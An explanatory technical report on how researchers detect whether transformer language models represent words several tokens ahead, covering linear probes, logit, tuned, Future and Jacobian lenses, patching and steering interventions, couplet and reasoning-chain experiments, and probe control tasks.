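# Finding features that represent future words in transformer language models: probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders

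## What it means for a model to represent a word it has not yet written

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Systems such as Claude and Llama write one small piece at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next piece, a sampling procedure picks one, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. This procedure does not require a plan for the rest of the sentence, but researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, have found that the numbers inside a model sometimes carry information about a word that will appear several steps later. This may mean only that an outside observer can guess the later word from those numbers, or it may mean that the model uses them to produce the word, or even to choose the words that lead up to it.

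### How a transformer produces the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters such as a line break. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

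$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p\big(w_k\mid w_{<k}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tokens in the text, $w_k$ is the token at place $k$, and $w_{<k}$ stands for everything before it.

Training adjusts the network's parameters until it gives real text a high probability, one token after another.

At each token position the network keeps a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. It has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. A stack of layers then updates it. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), and each part computes a new vector and adds it to the stream. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, then, leaving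 normalisation aside,

$$m_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)},\dots,h_i^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = m_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(m_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The MLP at position $i$ works only on the vector at position $i$. Attention works on the hidden states at position $i$ and all earlier positions. Each attention head takes a weighted sum of them, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at $i$. Only attention, therefore, moves information between positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the output. With no attention, such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes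 after "Barack".

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The network computes each hidden state from the text so far, so any information the state carries about a later word is a prediction. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free to hold such predictions. They believe, but did not measure, that the stream often reserves space for information about tokens other than the current one. A prediction made at an early position stays at that position as the model generates more text. It can affect a later word if attention heads at later positions copy it forward, or if it changes the words in between, since each of these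 becomes part of the input.

### A rhyme and an article

Two short texts illustrate the different claims. The first comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

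A model could improvise that line. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" without planning a particular ending, and only at the last position would the need to rhyme with "grab it" combine with the subject of carrots and hunger to favour "rabbit". Or it could compute "rabbit" as a candidate at the line break, before starting the second line, and then write a line that leads to it. Both processes would produce the same couplet, so reading the poem can't show which one the model used.

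In the other, smaller example, from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". English articles depend on the sound of the following word, so the correct choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet written.

The examples differ in look-ahead distance, the number of tokens from the position under study to the future word. Hanna and Ameisen count the next token as distance 1, so "accountant" is at distance 2 from "is", the shortest distance their definition of planning allows. Rhyming words are further away. Ma and Rui (2026) count distance the same way in *Where's the Plan?*, and the rhyming word in their generated couplets came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

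### Three claims of increasing strength

Someone who reports that a model "represents" a later word may be making any of these claims:

1. **The later word can be decoded from a hidden state.** A probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from hidden states, picks out "rabbit" from the state at the line break, or "accountant" from the state at "is", more often than a sensible baseline would.
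2. **The hidden state causes the later word.** If an experimenter removes "rabbit" from the state at the line break and puts "habit" in its place, the line ends in "habit". If the experimenter removes "accountant" from the state at "is", the model stops producing "accountant". This is forward planning.
3. **The same representation also shapes the words in between, so that the later word fits.** With "rabbit" in the state, the model writes a comparison ("like a starving"). With "habit" in the state it writes something that suits a habit, such as "His hunger was a powerful". With "accountant" in the state, the model writes "an" rather than "a". This is backward planning.

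A probe's ability to predict a future word does not show that the model is planning it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning because each number follows from the one before. Probes can also detect information that a network carries but never uses. Ma and Rui could decode a couplet's rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, but replacing that state had almost no effect on the rhyme. They say a position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe there predicts the rhyming word substantially better than probes at other positions do. They call it a "causally active planning site" only if swapping its hidden state for one from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme.

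The second claim is also easy to confuse with the third. Another of Hanna and Ameisen's cases is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has processed "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent "Austin" from appearing, which would be forward planning. But "is" would come next whatever the capital of Texas was, so the representation of "Austin" very likely does nothing to produce it. Backward planning requires the words between the representation and the target to depend on the target, as "an" depends on "accountant".

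### Where the published definitions differ

The terms forward and backward planning do not yet have one agreed meaning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating, at earlier positions, representations that "encode properties" of goal tokens at later positions. It defines backward planning as using those representations to generate the intermediate tokens. Only its definition of *successful* planning requires the representations to help cause the goal tokens, and it also requires the intermediate tokens to make the goal tokens more likely.

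Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two causal conditions. The model must have a representation of a token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $k>1$. They call this forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to output a context that "licenses" $t$, which they call backward planning.

On the wording alone, a successful probe could be evidence of forward planning for Maar and colleagues but not for Hanna and Ameisen. They differ less in practice, because Maar and colleagues do not base their case on probes. They ask for evidence of success and get it by intervening on the model.

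The disagreement over backward planning matters more in practice. Suppose an experimenter replaces "rabbit" with "green" at the line break, and the middle of the line changes, but the new middle leads to "green" no more readily than the old one did. Under Maar and colleagues' basic definition, this is still backward planning, though unsuccessful, because the model used the representation in generating the intermediate words. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes it. Their condition is also harder to measure, as they acknowledge, because most contexts license many words to some degree.

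A model may also represent a rhyme family, a set of rhyming words such as "night", "light" and "sight", rather than a particular word. For example, its state at the end of "grab it" might encode the sound that the next line must end on without favouring "rabbit" over "habit". Both "properties of goal tokens" and Hanna and Ameisen's "token or concept" are broad enough to include this. In their own work on couplets, Hanna and Ameisen treat representations of a rhyming sound as the most likely planning representations. Evidence that a model has selected a rhyme is therefore weaker than evidence that it has selected a word.

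Hanna and Ameisen's definition is the more useful of the two because it does not count decodability alone as planning. Both definitions concern a pattern of numbers and its effects on the output, and neither implies that a model has intentions.

### Changing the hidden state

To support the second or third claim, a researcher has to change something inside the model while it runs and observe what happens to the text. Most of the experiments use one of three interventions.

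Researchers can set an activation to zero to see how the output changes without it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cautions that zero has no special meaning for an activation, which is why some researchers substitute its average value over a dataset.

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state, or raises or lowers the activation of a single internal unit, to change the output in a chosen way. For example, Maar and colleagues take the average hidden state over lines that end in words like "pain", subtract the average over lines that end in words like "sick", and add the scaled difference to the hidden state at a single token.

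Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt. For example, one could run the model on the carrot line, replace its hidden state at the line break with the one from a line ending in "fright", and check whether the couplet now ends in a word like "night".

Some interventions disturb a network more than others. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can move a network away from the activations it produces naturally, and its behavior then may reveal little about how it normally works. Steering with a very large vector presumably carries the same risk. A patched state at least comes from a real run of the same model, although on different text. The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of intervention. A change in the final word is evidence only about forward planning. To test backward planning, researchers have to check whether the words before it suit the new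 target better than the old words did.

### Why the training objective leaves the question open

It is tempting to think that the matter needs no experiments. The training objective scores a model on the next token, so (the argument runs) the model has no reason to represent anything further ahead. This is a mistake, and the accountant example already shows why. Write $c$ for the text up to "is". The probability of "an" is a sum over the words $w$ that might come after it:

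$$P(\text{an}\mid c)=\sum_{w}P(\text{an},\,w\mid c)$$

A network that has computed "accountant" as the likely noun is well placed to get this sum right, so an objective that scores only the next token can reward a representation of the token after it. The objective does not require such a representation, because a network that had instead learned a direct association between talk of financial records and the word "an" would score equally well on this sentence.

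Training also favours preparation in a less obvious way. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out that the loss adds up the prediction errors at all positions in a text, and that later predictions depend, through attention, on earlier hidden states. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the copy of the model's shared parameters $\theta$ at work at position $i$. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change the parameters, is then

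$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the next-token prediction at position $i$. Those with $j>i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to reduce errors at later positions, so training can favour a computation that doesn't help predict the next token. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. But a later position may equally well use "breadcrumbs", information that was already useful for predicting the next token.

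Pre-training also works against planning through teacher forcing, in which the model continues from the real text and not from its own output. If the model gives "an" too low a probability, it is penalized for that error only at that position. The text still supplies "an", so the error doesn't affect the prediction of "accountant", and the model never has to finish a sentence in which it has wrongly written "a". Drawing on earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that models which learn from their own outputs through reinforcement learning may face more of it, but they did not test this.

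The couplet makes it even easier for a model to rhyme without representing the word in advance. At the end of the second line, the model can still attend to "grab it", so it can look up the rhyme then and produce "rabbit". Whether a particular model does this or already has the word ready at the line break depends on what it learned in training, and finding out requires examining its hidden states.

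## Reading later words with probes and vocabulary lenses

The simplest tool for finding a later word in a hidden state is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher runs the language model on many texts, records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position in each text, and notes which token comes $k$ places later. The probe turns $h$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

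$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

$W$ is a matrix with one row per token, and $b$ holds one extra number per token. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$, but not the language model, to lower the cross-entropy. For a single text, this is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that came $k$ places later.

In a small example, the vocabulary is "rabbit", "habit" and "green", and the hidden state is $h=(1,\,0.5)$. The rows of $W$ for the three words are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the entries of $b$ are 0, 0 and 0.5. The scores $Wh+b$ are then 2, 1 and −1, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the later word was "habit", the loss is $-\ln 0.259$, or about 1.35. A training step adds a small multiple of $h$ to the row for "habit" and subtracts a multiple of $h$ from each of the other two rows, in proportion to the probability that word received. With a step size of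 0.1, and with $b$ updated as well, the probability of "habit" rises from 0.259 to 0.325.

If the hidden states carried no information about the later word, training could usefully adjust only $b$, and the probe would predict the overall word frequencies for every text. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence of such information only if it beats a unigram baseline, which guesses from those frequencies alone.

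Researchers normally train a separate probe for each layer and each distance ahead. They can take the label from human-written text or from the model's own continuation. The continuation is the better label for studying planning, because a plan would concern what the model is about to write.

### Lenses that read the next token

A vocabulary lens also turns a hidden state into scores over the vocabulary, but it reuses the model's own output machinery. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training at all. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to a hidden state from an earlier layer $l$:

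$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well in late layers, but in early layers the output is often gibberish, because later layers change how the vector stores information as well as adding to it.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to correct for this. It has a linear map and a constant vector for each layer, trained to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

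Both lenses predict the next token. At "is" in the sentence about financial records, a good tuned lens outputs "an", even if the hidden state also clearly encodes "accountant". Finding "accountant" requires a lens that targets a later token.

### Future Lens: four ways to read GPT-J

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) built lenses to predict tokens beyond the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. They label the next token $N=0$, so their $N=1$ is look-ahead distance 2 in this report, and their furthest target, $N=3$, is distance 4. Their running example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New" and then "York". The lens must predict "York" from the hidden state at "in".

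They tried four methods. The direct probe is the linear probe described above, which scores all 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. The hidden-state map is also linear, but it predicts GPT-J's final-layer hidden state one or more positions later, which GPT-J's own decoder then turns into a word. They trained both on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, GPT-J's own training text, with a separate map for every layer and distance.

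The two remaining methods use the rest of the network as the decoder. In the fixed-prompt method, the experimenters run GPT-J on an unrelated phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and replace the hidden state at the phrase's last token with the state from "in" at the same layer. If the model then outputs "New York", the inserted state must have carried information about those words.

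A failure would be harder to interpret, since the state might contain the information in a form that this phrase doesn't bring out. The learned-prompt method therefore replaces the phrase with a soft prompt, ten trainable vectors that need not correspond to any words. Training keeps GPT-J frozen and adjusts these vectors to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction after the transplant and its prediction in the original text. Each layer gets its own soft prompt.

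The test set was 1,000 positions in the Pile. The score is the share of positions at which a method's top token agrees with GPT-J's own top token in the original context. Middle layers gave the best results, with a peak at layer 14 for the learned prompt. At that layer the four methods scored as follows at distance 2, split by the length of the token whose hidden state they read:

| Method | Last token under 4 characters | Last token of 4 or more characters |
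|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| Hidden-state map | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Fixed prompt | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| Learned prompt | 46.9% | 52.1% |

Short tokens made up 57.8% of the test set, so these figures average to about 25% for both linear methods, 20% for the fixed prompt and 49% for the learned prompt. A bigram model, the only baseline outside the four methods, scored 20.1%. It predicts a token from a single neighbouring token using counts from 900,000 documents.

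The paper's best-known figure, "more than 48% accuracy", describes the learned prompt at its best layers. It measures agreement with GPT-J's own output, not with the text a person wrote. The paper tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which probably makes the text easier than average.

More importantly, the learned prompt gets information that the linear methods do not. To score the prediction of "York", Pal and colleagues append the original next token, "New", to the soft prompt and let the network continue from there. The 48% therefore measures how well GPT-J can predict "York" from the transplanted state *and* the word "New". The bigram score, which is less than half as high, roughly indicates how often a neighbouring word is enough. But GPT-J predicts far better than a table of word pairs, so a stricter baseline would have used the same soft prompt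 and the same "New" with no transplanted state, or with a state from a different text. The linear methods' 25% is the cleaner evidence that a later token can be read from a single state, but it is only about five points above the bigram model.

Accuracy for the next token rose until the last layer, while accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle of the network and then fell. We would expect this if the last layers mainly predict the next token and overwrite information about later ones.

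Accuracy also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence. At distance 2, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. Much of the success may therefore come from stretches of text in which several tokens in a row are nearly certain. Long names, a likely source of such stretches, do not explain the result, since accuracy on multi-token names alone was 44%, 42% and 37% at distances 2, 3 and 4, similar to or slightly lower than accuracy on all text.

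In a demonstration on "Marty McFly from", the learned prompt decoded the layer 25 hidden state at "from" as "Back to the Future", while early layers gave place names such as "Australia". It also decoded the state at "Marty" as "Donough", presumably because the model was predicting "McDonough". Such a readout shows the model's current prediction, which can change with later text.

These results all come from one model, tested mostly on English text, with targets at most four tokens ahead. The couplets from the previous section require looking about twice that far ahead.

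### From ordinary text to couplets

Ma and Rui trained plain linear probes at longer distances on much newer models. As a control, they first used ordinary text. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, always taking its most likely next token, and trained probes on 1,000 of the passages to predict the generated token $k$ places ahead. They tested on the other 200, which gave about 21,000 token positions for each measurement and 95% confidence intervals of about half a percentage point either way. They counted a prediction as correct if the generated token was among the probe's top five.

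Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew. At $k=8$ it was indistinguishable from the unigram baseline at every layer in all three plotted models. So in ordinary prose, the linear probes detected no trace of the particular word eight tokens ahead. A more flexible probe, or a linear probe trained on more than 1,000 passages, might still detect one.

They then trained probes on couplets. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, wrote 1,200 couplets on varied subjects. Ma and Rui cut off each second line and had the model under study write its own. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They trained each probe to predict the last word of the model's line, here "night," from the hidden state at one position: the last word of the first line, the newline, or one of the first tokens of the second line. They again trained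 on 1,000 texts and tested on 200. They counted both exact matches and rhymes, which they identified with the Carnegie Mellon pronouncing dictionary.

The newline probe predicted the rhyme word, about eight tokens ahead, far better than the probes on ordinary text predicted words at that distance. The comparison slightly favors the couplets, because rhymed lines end in a narrower set of words than arbitrary prose contains, and the first line has already established the rhyme sound.

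In couplets, information about the rhyme is concentrated at the line boundary. On ordinary text, a probe does better the closer it is to its target. On couplets, however, probes at the last word of the first line and at the newline did much better than probes inside the second line, even though the second-line probes were closer to the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the confidence intervals for the two groups of probes did not overlap at the best layers.

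To compare models of different sizes, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the first generated token from the accuracy at the newline, and took the largest gap over all layers. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model, and every interval lay above zero. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the intervals included zero. The gap was clear only in the larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

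This pattern is probably real, but the smaller gaps are less certain. With 200 test couplets and dozens of layers, some layer will show a positive gap by chance, and an interval computed at the layer with the largest gap doesn't account for that selection. A gap of 0.38 is too large to explain this way, but a gap of 0.11 might partly result from choosing the layer with the largest gap.

The gap also doesn't identify what the newline state contains. Attention may have copied the sound of "fright" to the newline, and a probe could learn from 1,000 examples that lines after "fright" tend to end in "night". In that case, the newline state would contain a readable rhyme family but no chosen word, and the model might never use that information. Ma and Rui themselves raise the possibility of such passive copying. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe's $W$ also has about 1.4 billion entries, far more than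 1,000 couplets can determine, so only accuracy on the held-out couplets is meaningful.

### The horizon in written reasoning

Poems are unusual because their form partly determines a distant word. Reasoning models offer a different test because they write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. If a model plans, one might expect it to represent the conclusion of its argument in advance.

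Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 tasks, from arithmetic and logic puzzles to general-knowledge questions. Their reader, Tele-Lens, lies between a probe and a lens. It adds to the hidden state $H$ a learned vector $e_\delta$ for the distance $\delta$ (with $\delta=1$ for the next token), passes the sum through a narrow trained network, and applies the model's own output matrix $L$, which stays frozen:

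$$\tilde H=\mathrm{GeLU}\big((H+e_\delta)A\big)B,\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde H L)$$

$A$ compresses the state to 256 numbers and $B$ expands it again. GeLU is a standard nonlinear function, so this reader can detect some patterns that a linear probe would miss.

They applied it to Qwen3-32B as released and to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. They regard the smaller model as an upper bound because it writes shorter and more regular chains of thought. Even for the smaller model, the true token was among the top five predictions more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Accuracy kept falling up to the eighth token, the furthest they tried, and fell fastest on questions of knowledge and meaning. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B on every task.

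The exceptions were tasks such as Parity, in which the model checks whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. For these tasks, the reader could predict words well ahead. But their chains of thought follow a fixed pattern, like the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, so this is weak evidence of a plan.

A further experiment on Parity supports this. Xu and colleagues trained the reader to predict the model's final answer, "even" or "odd", from each point in the chain of thought. While any digit remained uncounted, the reader gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, no better than chance. Right after the model had counted the last digit, the probability jumped to 0.97 in the smaller model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. Before then, the reader could predict the wording of the next steps but not the final answer. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, by contrast, the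 reader could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, though less accurately than the model did when it answered directly.

These results fit the control on ordinary text. Probes and lenses can usually read exact words a few tokens ahead, and they can read further ahead when the form of the text constrains what comes later.

A probe or lens that reads out exact words may miss less specific information about later text. A hidden state could encode that the next paragraph will be about the cost of a project without encoding any particular word in it. *Parascopes*, a 2025 study by Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, examines what activations encode about these longer stretches of future text. Ma and Rui list it among the earlier work that found information compatible with planning in some models. Evidence that a state encodes a paragraph's topic is at best indirect evidence that it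 encodes a particular future word.

### The Jacobian lens

All the methods so far, except the logit lens and the fixed prompt, learn from examples to predict a next or later word. A map trained this way will use anything in the hidden state that correlates with the later word, whether or not the model uses it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) propose a lens that avoids this by starting from the network's response to small changes. They developed it at Anthropic and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

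The construction starts with a single text. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$, and imagine nudging the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer state at position $t$. Through attention, it also changes the final-layer states at later positions $t'$. For each pair of positions, the Jacobian matrix

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

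records these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final state changes with the $j$-th number of the earlier one.

A Jacobian from one text mixes general facts about the model with the peculiarities of that text. So Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, from a source that resembles the model's training data:

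$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This leaves one square matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by that matrix and then applies the usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The two are the same at the final layer because a state there affects only its own position. The average is therefore a multiple of the identity, and the normalisation removes the scalar factor.

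The condition $t'\ge t$ makes the lens relevant to future words. Suppose a unit increase in some component of the hidden state has no effect on the output at the same position, but raises the score of "rabbit" at a later position by 0.4 in half of all cases. An average over $t'=t$ alone would give this component a weight of zero, so it could never cause the lens to display "rabbit". Including later positions gives it a positive weight. A passage of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs with $t'\ge t$, and only 128 of these have $t'=t$.

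Gurnee and colleagues also built one version from same-position effects only and another from strictly later effects only, and found all the variants fairly consistent. The model may store "a word to say now" and "a word to say later" in similar directions.

The lens also gives each token a direction in the residual stream. The direction for "rabbit" is its row of $W_UJ_\ell$, and the larger a hidden state's component along it, the higher "rabbit" ranks in the readout. Researchers can add this vector to a hidden state, remove it, or swap it for another word's vector.

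The Jacobian lens does not show when a word will appear. A probe at $k=8$ predicts the eighth token, and that prediction is either right or wrong. The lens averages over all later positions, so a high rank for "rabbit" means only that, across many texts, states like this one tend to make the model output "rabbit" at some point. The model may never write it in this text. For example, given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Calling a word in the readout a *future* word therefore requires separate evidence that the model goes on to write it.

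### What the lens shows about planned rhymes

Gurnee and colleagues provide that evidence for one couplet. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." They then swapped the state's components along the "fight" and "light" directions and left everything else unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

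The adjective before the rhyme changed to fit the new ending, so this is more than a readout. Still, it is a single example, and the exchange acted at every token position at once. It shows that the "fight" direction affects the line, but not that the model had chosen "fight" at the line break, because the whole effect may have come from changing the state just before "coming", two tokens from the rhyme.

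A broader test compared the Jacobian lens with the logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, the researchers knew a concept that the model should be computing but not writing as its next word. One set was poetry, for which they applied the lenses at a newline. A lens succeeded if the expected word was among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, and the researchers combined results across many values of $k$ into one score. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was substantial on poetry, where the tuned lens found almost nothing.

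The tuned lens fails here because it is trained to predict the next token. After a newline, it mostly returned whitespace. In the early layers it hardly uses the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues found that its advantage over the logit lens there comes almost entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input. The Jacobian lens is better at finding later words, but by their measure it is the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. In the last few layers all three lenses agree, as expected, since the model is by then preparing its output.

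The poetry test shows that the expected rhyme is easier to find with one lens than with another, but it has no baseline for how often an unplanned word would appear in the same list. When the first line ends in "night", the second has only a few likely endings, so a lens that displayed all the words that rhyme with "night" would often include the right one.

### Words the lens cannot name

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a word that the tokeniser splits. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The lens could therefore fail to show a planned rhyme on a longer or rarer word even when the model's state represents it.

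The template lens, one of two extensions that Gurnee and colleagues tried, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear, and the researchers averaged the model's hidden states at the stopping points. They then subtracted the mean over all words and rescaled the result by the inverse covariance of the states to get the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say the word from other contexts. On reasoning questions that depend on an unspoken concept, the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as concepts got longer. But the template lens learns from correlation, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the final answer.

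The oracle lens produces whole phrases. It uses a second language model, which is rewarded in training for proposing phrases whose directions add up to something close to the hidden state. At most positions, the phrases it found for Claude Haiku 4.5 were predictions of upcoming text. At the words "for k" in a piece of code, for example, the lens produced ", v in list(d.items(". This method is perhaps the closest so far to reading several upcoming tokens directly from the hidden state. It takes a lot of compute, because it requires training two extra models, and on average its phrases account for only 31% of the variation in the hidden state.

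At some positions, the Jacobian lens's top words make no sense to a human reader, and the researchers do not know whether they are noise or content they fail to recognise. In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all readouts are noise. The lens also produces a list of words without grammar, so it may include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related.

### Attempts to reproduce it

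The Jacobian lens needs no labels and little data. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages were enough for it to beat the other two lenses. They released their code, and outsiders have been able to try the lens on small open models.

*JLence*, a reimplementation for a single Apple computer, covers four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its code follows a written description of the method. One check compared the computed derivatives with the measured effects of small nudges, and the two agreed to within about 2%. *JLence* reports reproducing five of six findings. On a prompt that asks for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the lens ranked "Paris" first, with "France" close behind, at layer 25 of 42 in the largest model. This was six layers before the logit lens ranked "Paris" first.

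That is a good test of the lens but a poor test of look-ahead, because "Paris" is the very next token. The lens found it at an earlier layer, rather than at an earlier position in the text. *JLence* includes no experiments on rhymes, so it doesn't confirm the result on planned words.

The finding about selectivity did not replicate. In Claude, exchanging the "Spanish" and "French" directions changed the model's answers to questions about a Spanish passage, but its continuation of the passage stayed in Spanish. In the small models, the same exchange also turned the continuation into French. Removing the small models' most active lens directions also did no more specific damage to reasoning than removing random ones. *JLence* attributes this to the size of the models, which is plausible, but its method for choosing the directions to remove also differed from the original. Whatever the cause,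 if exchanging two directions in a small model changes its behaviour broadly, a changed line of verse is weaker evidence that one particular planned word was responsible.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, describes a second trial, which used Gemma-3-4B and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" from layer 21 of 34, then "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. In the natural continuation, "eight legs", the word "legs" is at distance 2, so this may be a small example of a later word becoming readable before the next one. But "legs" could equally appear because the model needs the concept to arrive at "eight".

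*J-Space* adds criticisms that apply to any search for planned words. Near-duplicate tokens, such as a word with and without a capital or its translation into another language, crowd the top of the list. A token with several meanings gets only one direction. The linear approximation is imperfect, and the lens can miss anything the model stores in a form that isn't ready to be put into words. For example, it might miss a rhyme that the model stores only as a sound, with no word attached. A probe could detect that rhyme if someone thought to train one on rhyme families.

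## What a high probe score does and does not show

In the couplet experiments, a probe at the newline often predicts the word that will end the next line. It is tempting to conclude that the model has already chosen that word and will use the choice when it gets there. The conclusion rests on four statements:

1. The probe predicts the later word in texts outside its training set.
2. The prediction comes from the hidden state, and not from associations that the probe memorized in training.
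3. The state holds information about the later word itself, beyond simple facts about the earlier text that tend to go with it.
4. The model uses this information to write the word.

Researchers observe only the first of these. They have to infer the rest, and each can be false even if everything above it is true.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so its score may partly reflect the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes the vector for a word and assigns one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each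 word and memorise its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, three probes scored as follows:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

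The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on real part-of-speech tags, but it can also learn almost any arbitrary labelling. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech than the linear probe's score. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and made arbitrary labels harder to memorize. Dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

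Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word easier to identify, and that the probe uses the word's identity to guess its tag.

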